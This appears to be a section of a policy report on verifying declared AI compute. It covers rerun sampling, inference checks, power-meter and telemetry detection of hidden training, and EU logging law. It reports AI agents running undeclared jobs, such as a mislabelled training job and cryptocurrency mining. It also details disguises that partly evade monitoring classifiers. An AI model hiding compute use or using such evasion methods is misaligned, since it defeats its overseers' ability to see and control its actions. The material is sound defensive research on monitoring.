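### Commit first, sample afterwards

The operator divides each job into segments, such as 100 steps of a training run or one batch of queries to a finished model. The check then has four steps:

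1. As the job runs, the operator saves the state of the work at the end of each segment. In training, this state is mainly the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. The operator hashes the inputs, the code and the saved states, and gives the verifier the hashes. This commits the operator to one version of events without revealing any data.
3. The verifier picks segments at random.
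4. The operator loads the data for those segments onto a machine that both sides trust. The machine checks the data against the hashes, repeats each segment from its starting state and compares the result with the saved end state.

The end state of one segment is the starting state of the next, so the operator cannot pass off unrelated pieces of work as one job.

The operator must not be able to predict the sample before committing. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested a system for checking a model's answers and found that if the operator's own commitments determine the sample, the operator can easily steer the sample away from false work. The verifier should therefore accept exactly one set of commitments per job and only then supply a fresh random number.

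If a share p of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, each check misses with probability 1 − p, so

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of segments are false, checking 300 randomly chosen segments gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) points out that the total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

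That suits a search for large amounts of hidden compute. In the example facility, 1% of the declared use is 63,000 chip-hours. If each segment were one chip-hour of work, 300 reruns on similar chips would take 300 chip-hours, or about 0.005% of the declared use.

The formula holds only if rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If reruns exposed only half of the false segments they checked, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting falsification in 1% of the segments. The segments should also represent equal amounts of compute, or the operator could concentrate the false work in a few large ones. Sampling is also a poor way to find a single false segment. Lim and Yong checked three randomly chosen parts out of 161 in a 70-billion-parameter model's calculation, which gave them a 1.9% chance of hitting one particular false part. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the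 same fault.

The trusted machine may be the hardest part to arrange. The operator needs its data and model kept safe, and the verifier needs assurance that the machine won't simply report whatever the operator wants. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". An operator checking its own agent has a much easier task, because it can repeat the work on a machine where the agent has no credentials. For job 70562, it could ask for the queries that the 64 chips answered and rerun a sample. If the job had really been training, the agent would have no answers to show unless it used more compute to produce some.

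### Why honest runs can differ

A mismatch is evidence of cheating only if rerunning honest work would have given a match, and often it would not. Computers round the result of almost every operation on fractions, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the partial results depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together.

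The differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model chooses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose its most likely next token, and still produced 80 different outputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the differences can accumulate over a whole training run until the weights differ.

Most of this variation is not random. Cankaya ran two popular serving programs without any special settings and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever he fixed the chip model, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the batch size. The only randomness he found came from a few routines in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A verifier can therefore allow a margin for rounding or require enough information to reproduce the rounding exactly.

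### Training runs

Even without rounding, a verifier could not check a training run by starting over. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs from different random starting points end in different, equally valid models. However, a verifier can closely repeat a short stretch of training from a committed state.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) applied this idea so that a developer could prove it had done the work behind a model. The verifier repeats the steps between two saved states and accepts the segment if

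‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the weights the developer saved, W′ is the weights the verifier obtained, and ε is the margin allowed for rounding. The argument for the scheme's security was empirical. Faking a record seemed to take as much computation as training the model honestly.

Attacks on the scheme undermined that case. An early one, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), assumed that the attacker knew the model and could alter the training data, as any operator under inspection could. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that a verifier could defeat the existing attacks by changing its settings, then presented new ones that worked across settings and used a fraction of the compute. It concluded that a provably robust version requires a better theory of how training works.

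*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the method to regulation, where the problem is harder still. An operator that wants to fake a record has the real one to work from, and may be willing to spend more on the fake than the original run cost. In this design, the chip's firmware copies the weights in memory at random moments and stores a hash of each snapshot. The operator keeps a training transcript of the settings, the data in order and the saved states. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and for each hash the operator must produce a transcript that leads to the weights that were hashed.

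Shavit suggests that the operator also commit to its settings and data before training begins. The operator cannot know at that point what weights a chip will hold when the firmware takes a snapshot, so it cannot tailor a false transcript to match the snapshot. This approach is hard to extend to reinforcement learning in which the training data are produced only during the run.

Shavit estimates that larger runs take fewer inspections to catch, because they leave snapshots on more chips. He assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, catching a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would require about 3,000 chip inspections a year, while catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would require only 60. Catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million faster chips worldwide would require about 232,000 inspections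 a year. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many frontier chips as he assumed, and the number of inspections needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

The framework is still a design. It needs firmware that the operator cannot replace, and Shavit left it to later research to find a secure way of checking transcripts. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to test for code and data designed to fool partial reruns.

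In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a test that needs less computation. A language model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after seeing them, so its saved states carry traces of which data it learned from and in what order. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested the method and found that it could not reliably detect extra data, because the traces of the declared data remain whatever else the developer has added. This is a serious gap for compute accounting, since extra data usually means extra training.

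Newer systems go back to repeating the work, with stronger commitments. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the need to allow for rounding differences by training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on software that fixes the order of every addition. They published the data, the code and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat any step on a different make of chip, including an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the same bits.

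The run processed 400 billion tokens, or about 85,000 steps at its main batch size. Rerunning 300 random steps would probably expose a developer that had falsified 1% of them, but would have only a 0.35% chance of including any particular step. Missing a single step matters for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a developer can plant with a few data points. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to cover every step between them. A missed step matters less to a regulator who is counting compute, because one step is a negligible share of the run.

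Requiring exact results made the software much slower. On 48 H100s, it processed 217,500 tokens per second, 5.2 times slower than a standard setup's 1.14 million. The real run also hashed the model's state after each step, which reduced the rate to 169,400, or 6.7 times slower than the standard setup. Few companies would accept this slowdown for their largest models. Much of it probably comes from requiring the same result on every kind of hardware, so a verifier with the same chips as the operator could relax that requirement. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for the deterministic software behind its V4 models.

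Liu and Sharma's own system adds much less overhead. At every weight update, it computes a compact fingerprint of the model and adds it to a signed hash chain, and it reruns a random 1% of updates while training continues. For a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. An operator that falsified 300 updates would again face a 95% chance of detection, this time because each false update has a 1% chance of being rerun. In tests, the system almost always detected when data was added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

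The saving depends on trusting a program that controls the reruns on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscated the program to stop the trainer from forging or altering its behaviour, and they describe this protection as an engineering assumption. That assumption seems reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models that they built, but a government could spend years reverse-engineering such a program. A regulator would do better to run the program in a TEE or repeat the sampled updates on its own machines.

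### Models in service

An operator might declare that it served a large model when it served a compressed version, which would free chip-hours for other work. A verifier can check for this by rerunning served queries if it has the queries, the answers and the declared model's weights. It can feed a query and its answer through the model together instead of generating the answer token by token, which processes three to five times as many tokens per second, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

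*TOPLOC* (2025) has the operator store a compact record of the largest values in the model's final layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or number precision and raised no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model with the help of untrusted computers. The project paid for batches that passed the check and penalised those that failed. The paper reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers.

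TOPLOC applies one tolerance to all models. Karvonen and colleagues found this too crude to detect small changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. They instead set the tolerance by measurement. The verifier first runs the declared model on trusted machines, perhaps with several kinds of chip, and records how much the honest results vary. It then flags an operator whose results differ from the reference by more than this variation can explain.

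The main method, Token-DiFR, uses only the model's answers. Models normally pick each token partly at random, but if the operator and verifier use the same random seed, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how much higher its own copy of the model scored another token than the operator's token, and averages these gaps over many tokens. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, instead compares compressed internal values from the model, which provide evidence even where the tokens match.

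| Method | What the operator must supply | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes per token | All changes detected in its own tests, but its single tolerance missed quantisation in later ones |
| Token-DiFR | The random seed | 4-bit quantisation detected within 300 tokens, subtler compression within 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed internal values, 25–75% smaller than existing methods need | 4-bit quantisation detected within 2 tokens |
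| Cankaya's exact rerun | Chip model, software versions and batch sizes, with a hash of one internal state | No differences in 71 million values from one part of a model |

The DiFR results assume that the verifier accepts false alarms in 1% of honest batches. A verifier that tests 1,000 honest batches should therefore expect about ten false alarms, and should retest with more tokens before accusing anyone. Karvonen and colleagues' standard score could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers when the hardware matched, but not when they accepted several kinds of chip as honest.

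Methods that compare internal values also cannot rule out that the operator produced the text by other means and ran the declared model over it afterwards. They show only that the text and the values belong together. Token-DiFR also checks the choice of tokens. Both DiFR methods need the model's weights, so customers can use them on open models, but a company with a secret model would have to give the verifier access to a trusted machine.

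Several projects from 2026 try to do without a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the model's calculations identical on every run, so a rerun of honestly declared work must match exactly. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model generate text at full speed, then checks the text by recalculating in a fixed order and rolls back if the results differ. Cankaya leaves the serving software unchanged and reproduces its rounding. His program imitates the arithmetic of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier doesn't need the same hardware as the operator. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design most frontier models use, and his results do not cover training.

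Cankaya estimates that three server processors could recheck 3,200 query-and-answer sequences a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the chips' rounding would take 30 or more processors. If 0.1% of the records were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. But the 3,200 sequences come from only 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have 50 samples, and the chance would drop to about 5%. A verifier should therefore draw its sequences from many different batches, even though this means repeating more work around each one.

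### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or having anyone repeat the work. The operator turns the calculation into a set of equations and produces a short proof that they hold, which the verifier can check much faster than redoing the calculation. Producing the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Lim and Yong reduce the time by proving only a sample of the model's parts. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model with room for eight tokens, proving all 47 parts took 1,256 seconds and proving seven took 277. For the 70-billion-parameter model, proving five of 163 parts took 1,259 seconds, and the verifier needed 46 seconds and no access to the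 weights. Their prototype does not hide the data, so it is not yet zero-knowledge. It also proves a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which for the smaller model chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server proves how far its answers are from those of the claimed model, rather than proving the exact calculation. For training, *OVIG* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs as still too demanding for routine use on large models.

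### What a matching rerun leaves open

A matching rerun confirms that the declared inputs and code produce the declared result. It does not show how long the chips took, so compute accounting still needs an estimate of utilisation. Lim and Yong state that even a proof of every part of a calculation does not show how much physical computation took place. Similarly, Shavit points out that a company that disclosed its training transcripts could also have trained models it never disclosed.

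Some of these designs can detect traces of undeclared work. In Cankaya's tests, extra requests in a batch usually changed the rounding of the others, so an exact rerun might expose a batch that was larger than declared. The effect disappeared for some batch sizes and for long inputs, and some software is designed to prevent it. Shavit's snapshots go further because the firmware takes them whether or not the operator has declared a job. A snapshot without a matching transcript would need explaining. But this evidence comes from the chip's own records, so it is only as reliable as the firmware and the list of chips.

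Rerunning declared work cannot reveal a secret model trained on chips that the operator left off its inventory. The verifier can only rerun segments of declared work, and those will all match, whether it checks 300 or all of them.

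## What can power meters and chip sensors reveal?

Physical measurement might reveal work the operator never declared, because a chip draws power whether or not anyone has logged its job. The readings can come from sensors inside the chip, a probe on its power cable, or a meter on the supply to the whole building. Readings taken further from the chip are harder for the operator to forge but give less detail about any one job.

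### Why training leaves a trace

A chip calculates by switching transistors, and every switch takes a little energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power draw at any moment as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A chip's overhead is the power it draws without doing any work. On an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the measured overhead ranged from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what the chip had just been doing. An A100 that is training a model draws about 370 watts, so a power reading can easily expose a busy chip that the log lists as idle.

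It is harder to tell what a busy chip is doing. A model serving users runs only forward passes, in which data go through the model and an answer comes out. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token. Higher energy use alone does not identify training, since a chip could be serving three times as many tokens. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic does not identify it either. Of 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100, 101 had a balance within the range typical of training.

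The pattern of power draw over time is more distinctive. During an optimiser update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the most useful signal for distinguishing training from serving.

Large training runs also have a slower rhythm. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of datacentre power, this cycle repeats about once a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and the power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronised, their power swings add up and can be detected from outside the building. Serving lacks this shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

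### Total energy is weak evidence

A verifier might hope to divide a facility's energy use by the energy per operation and compare the result with the declared compute. The trouble is that the energy per operation varies widely. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests on an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and to a lesser extent on the data. The same meter reading could therefore come from a small amount of expensive work or a large amount of cheap work. They derive a limit on what an operator could hide:

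hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Even if the verifier has confirmed the declared number format, the limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared format, and hidden work might use a faster one. This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. But the researchers also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the undeclared work came to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

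The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier reruns the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and assumes that hidden work uses at least as much energy as the pieces of a language model that the researchers measured. But no current method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and 5.9% of capacity is still about three times the unexplained 2% in the example facility. Energy totals can therefore support a claim that chips were idle, but they reveal little about how much work busy chips did. Three other studies use power measurements to identify what kind of work was running, with better results.

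### Telemetry from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Software can collect these once a second without slowing the chip, and the readings reveal nothing about the model or its data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were serving runs and 185 were other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training runs.

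The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from new runs. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not. On GPU models left out of its training data, its accuracy was above 99% for ordinary work. Classifiers trained on a single GPU model did much worse, and some trained on consumer chips were wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A verifier should therefore collect training examples from a range of hardware.

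These results assume that nobody can switch off, forge or replay the readings. This assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider checks a customer who has no control over the host machine, or when an operator checks an agent that lacks administrator rights. It is not reasonable when a regulator checks an operator, because until chips have a protected telemetry channel, the operator could replay yesterday's readings from a serving job while the chip trains a model.

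An external meter can provide a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The two agreed well for ordinary jobs, where each additional watt the GPU reported came with another 0.97 watts at the wall. The rest of the computer normally drew 68–80 watts, but it drew 180–230 watts under some kinds of disguised training because the disguise kept the main processor busy. This extra draw did not appear in the GPU's telemetry.

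### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's current without using the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the cables that supply an H200, a newer NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and measured the current from its magnetic field 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

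The equipment could probably be much simpler, because almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one sample in 256. Access is the greater obstacle, because the verifier has to reach each machine, protect the probe from tampering and probably keep staff on site.

All of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings came from one chip, and the serving recordings included only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a later experiment with the same GPU model and a similar probe, suggests that these limits matter. It tested two classifiers built from their published recordings. One detected all three disguised runs of a certain type but also classed every window of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one of the three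 runs completely. Differences in how the two studies sampled and filtered the current may explain some of these errors. Even so, a verifier shouldn't assume that a classifier that performs well in one laboratory will work in another.

### A meter for the whole facility

A meter on a building's supply is the easiest to install and secure, but it records thousands of chips at once, together with the cooling. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that looks for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. That rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector works in four steps:

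1. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how far the signal at each frequency stands out from the typical level.
3. It finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score, where the score is (total signal along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of training-free recordings reach.

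A steady or slowly drifting rhythm in power use scores highly because one smooth path can follow it, but serving uses power too irregularly for that.

In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly regular runs, but only 23% after moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An electricity company's billing meter would be too slow, since it typically records a total every 15 or 30 minutes.

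The main weakness is that all these recordings are synthetic. Published measurements support the simulated training, but the researchers had to build their own model of serving. They have not compared that model with real facilities, whose data are mostly proprietary. A real facility's ordinary power use could be more regular than the model assumes, which would make false alarms more common.

| Measurement | Tested on | Result for training | False alarms | What the verifier has to trust |
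|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in telemetry | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.9% of 30-second windows detected | 3.06% of other windows | The chip's readings and the software that delivers them |
| Probe on the power cable | 930 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work | Included in the 97% | The probe and its physical security |
| Facility meter | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% detected | 1% | The meter and a realistic model of ordinary power use |

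The percentages can't be used to rank the three methods, because each study used different workloads and the last used no real facility. The final column is a better basis for choosing between them. Built-in telemetry suits an operator checking its agents, but a regulator checking an operator needs its own instrument.

### Disguised training

Each research team also tested training runs disguised as other work. Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, tested their classifiers on disguises left out of the classifiers' training data, since a real operator might well invent a new one.

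| Study | Disguised training detected | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 92% on average over 20 types of disguise, 43% for the hardest | No figure given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three types, 48–88% for a fourth | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% in 43 of 46 settings, but only 27% of five-minute windows for the most effective disguise | 93% more compute for the most effective disguise, 267% for the next |

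The averages overstate how well the classifier would catch a cheating operator, who will choose the disguise that works best. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, the evader had full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and some of the disguises escaped that version up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on, but only 43% of the hardest type when that type was missing from its training examples. A verifier would therefore benefit from keeping its classifier secret and updating it regularly.

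Training on several chips was much harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it in tests with up to eight GPUs, partly because chips that train together have to exchange data in distinctive patterns. This is encouraging because a run large enough to worry a regulator would need far more than eight GPUs, but Rahman and Tajdari have not tested training across more than one machine.

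Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that flags the brief dip of a single optimiser update. They set the rule's threshold to cause no new false alarms in their own ordinary recordings, so it may well cause some elsewhere.

Even a disguise that works makes training less efficient. By Gargiulo and Kulp's figures, a hidden run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The disguises that work best against the facility meter don't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each token, so it needs more tokens. If this increased the compute needed by 93%, a hidden run that would otherwise just fit within the example facility's 144,000 unexplained chip-hours would need about 278,000, making it easier to find by compute accounting. The 93% figure comes from training a model with only 30 million parameters, and better tuning reduced it to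 81%. The figure for a frontier model could be quite different.

### The false-alarm problem

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a facility that never trains anything would still set off about three alarms a day on each meter, and a regulator with 100 meters would receive nearly 300. The problem is worse for chip telemetry. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, each chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day, or roughly 880,000 for a facility with 10,000 chips, which is too many to investigate.

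The verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many windows. Suppose it investigates only when at least ten of a day's 288 windows trigger an alarm. If false alarms occur independently, an honest facility would reach ten on fewer than one day in 1,000. A disguised run that the detector catches in only 8% of windows would set off about 23 alarms a day, so the verifier would almost certainly investigate it.

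Kimpson and colleagues tested a more flexible rule that lets the verifier stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that score at least as high. They convert it into a multiplier:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window that scores in the top 1% has p = 0.01 and multiplies the running total by 5. A window with the lowest possible score halves it. At an honest facility the multipliers average about 1, so the total rarely grows large. The rule raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at an honest facility below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. No single window can multiply the total by more than about 35, so even the clearest training run takes two windows, or ten minutes, to trigger an alarm.

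In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms, consistent with the target of 0.1%. Against one of the two most effective disguises, it caught every run within six hours. Against the other, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% looked so much like ordinary work that more time would not have helped. A verifier may want to restart the rule regularly, because a long quiet period lowers the total and delays the detection of later training. Restarting it daily at 100 facilities would produce about 37 false alarms a year at the target rate, which seems manageable.

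Combining windows removes only chance errors. A harmless load that resembles training will do so in every window, so combining them strengthens the false evidence against an honest operator. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train nothing, including a repetitive non-AI calculation, a chip's own power controller and serving requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three classifiers labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. One of the five ran every step of training and then discarded the result. Its power use is identical to real training, so no power meter could distinguish the two.

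A verifier could learn which regular signals a facility's equipment produces and discount them, as gravitational-wave observatories do with interference from their own instruments. It should also respond to an alarm by asking questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares alarms with anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The operator might answer, for example, by identifying the job responsible and letting the verifier rerun part of it.

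### When neither the chip nor its host is trusted

A verifier with no probe and no reason to trust the chip's readings can still give the chip work and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues tested this approach for cases where the operator may have altered both the GPU and its host computer. Three of their tests use puzzles that need sustained calculation, so the answer arrives late if other work is using the same parts of the chip. Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

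The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data, 60 gigabytes on an H100 in the experiment. It then asks, at unpredictable moments, for a calculation that must read the data in random order. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, some of the data no longer fitted in the GPU's memory and the delay was easy to detect.

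The puzzles slow legitimate work and increase power use. The memory test has little effect on either, but it occupies most of the GPU's memory, so it would be impractical on chips running declared jobs. It looks more promising for chips that the operator says are idle, where the verifier would otherwise have to cut the power or rely on meters.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one, and they have not yet set formal thresholds. The tests also do not prove what a GPU was doing. One of their techniques can identify the model of GPU that answered, but not which GPU of that model it was. For now, timed challenges are best seen as additional evidence where better instruments are unavailable.

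### What an agent's small job would leave visible

A building's power meter is poorly suited to finding an agent's small job. If an agent started a training job on one A100 that the scheduler lists as idle, the chip's power draw would rise by around 300 watts. In a building with 10,000 such chips, which draw 3.7 megawatts when all are busy, that is less than 0.01% of the total. The fluctuations in power during training would be even smaller. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changes a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip never has to pause to exchange results with other chips. Their facility detector also treats several small training runs as part of the normal background.

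The same job would be obvious to anyone who measured that chip's power draw. An operator can compare each chip's built-in power readings with the scheduler's log and investigate any chip that draws 370 watts with no job assigned. If the agent might have administrator rights on the machine, the operator should take the readings from the hypervisor or from a meter on the rack's power supply.

An agent could also run its own work alongside a declared serving job, when the chip is expected to be busy. The best evidence on this comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which tests a monitor that raises an alarm at anything unlike the declared work. The alarm requires three of five consecutive windows to look unusual, so that isolated errors don't trigger it. The experiment inserted 188 episodes of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, into recordings of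 serving. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for those that set off a new alarm.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half hour of serving produced no false alarms, which is too little data to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The experiment also used only one GPU and one small model. In a separate check, a monitor that had learned from a few minutes of serving on one day flagged 29% of honest serving on other days, so an operator should record reference data over several sessions. The operator should also run a known training job from time to time to confirm that the monitor still reacts.

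Monitoring for anything undeclared can also catch an agent's hidden jobs that aren't training, such as the cryptocurrency mining in the ROME case. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, this monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier built to recognise training raised no alarm.

If the agent mislabels a whole job, the operator can check the share of windows flagged. Job 70562 ran on 64 chips for 12 hours, which gives 92,160 windows of 30 seconds. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, about 2,800 of them would be flagged if the job was actually serving, and about 91,000 if it was training. With a difference that large, the operator wouldn't need to work out whether any single alarm was correct. If the agent ran its job on another company's machines, the extra power would appear only on that company's meters.

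## What do laws and standards require, and what does logging cost?

Operators that adopt witnesses, second writers or power meters today mostly do so by choice. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs of how they behave in use. Those logs don't cover how much compute a system consumes, and the Act's only requirement on compute is documentation of a model's training.

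### The EU's logging duties

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The table follows the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024.

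| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 13(3)(f) | Provider | Where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
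| Article 21(2) | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for Annex I products. Late technical standards were one of the stated reasons. A system on the market before its date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

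Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks or major modifications, or to monitor the system once it is in use. As the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list, which includes the start and end of each use, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The start and end times are the closest Article 12 comes to a compute log, and it does not require a count of chips. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, and the research agent in the sample entry would probably not be.

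The Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but a provider that edits its own log is not an unauthorised third party. The Act also does not require an independent writer. Article 19 refers to logs that the system generates automatically, so a file that a harness writes about itself could satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues, who proved that such a file cannot establish its own completeness, object that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim or who or what must write them. The 2026 amendment left the 2024 wording of Article 12 unchanged; the current text is reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

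The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep logs only if they control them. The most convincing record of an agent's work is one that neither controls, so the Act doesn't ensure that anyone keeps it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page also gives six months as the minimum time deployers must keep logs, which may be too short. The OpenAI agent activity that Asymmetric Security analysed ran from March to September 2026. A company that deleted logs after exactly six months would have started losing the earliest entries before the activity ended.

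As a partial remedy, the amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order the operators it supervises directly to retain any data and documents it needs to assess their compliance. The office can also inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and fine operators for incorrect or incomplete answers. A retention order stops routine deletion but cannot recover entries that an operator has already deleted or never made.

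### Documenting training compute

Separate duties have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Annex XI requires them to document the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that they will.

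The provider could meet the documentation duty with a total and a short explanation. Annex XI does not require a list of jobs, a hash of the underlying records or evidence from anyone else. It also lets a provider that does not know its energy consumption estimate it from the compute used. An estimate calculated from a false declaration of compute will always agree with that declaration, so this option removes a check that a metered energy figure might have provided.

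The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Companies that build products on the model receive less information under Annex XII. That information does not include training compute, so these companies would have difficulty noticing a false figure.

### US compute reporting

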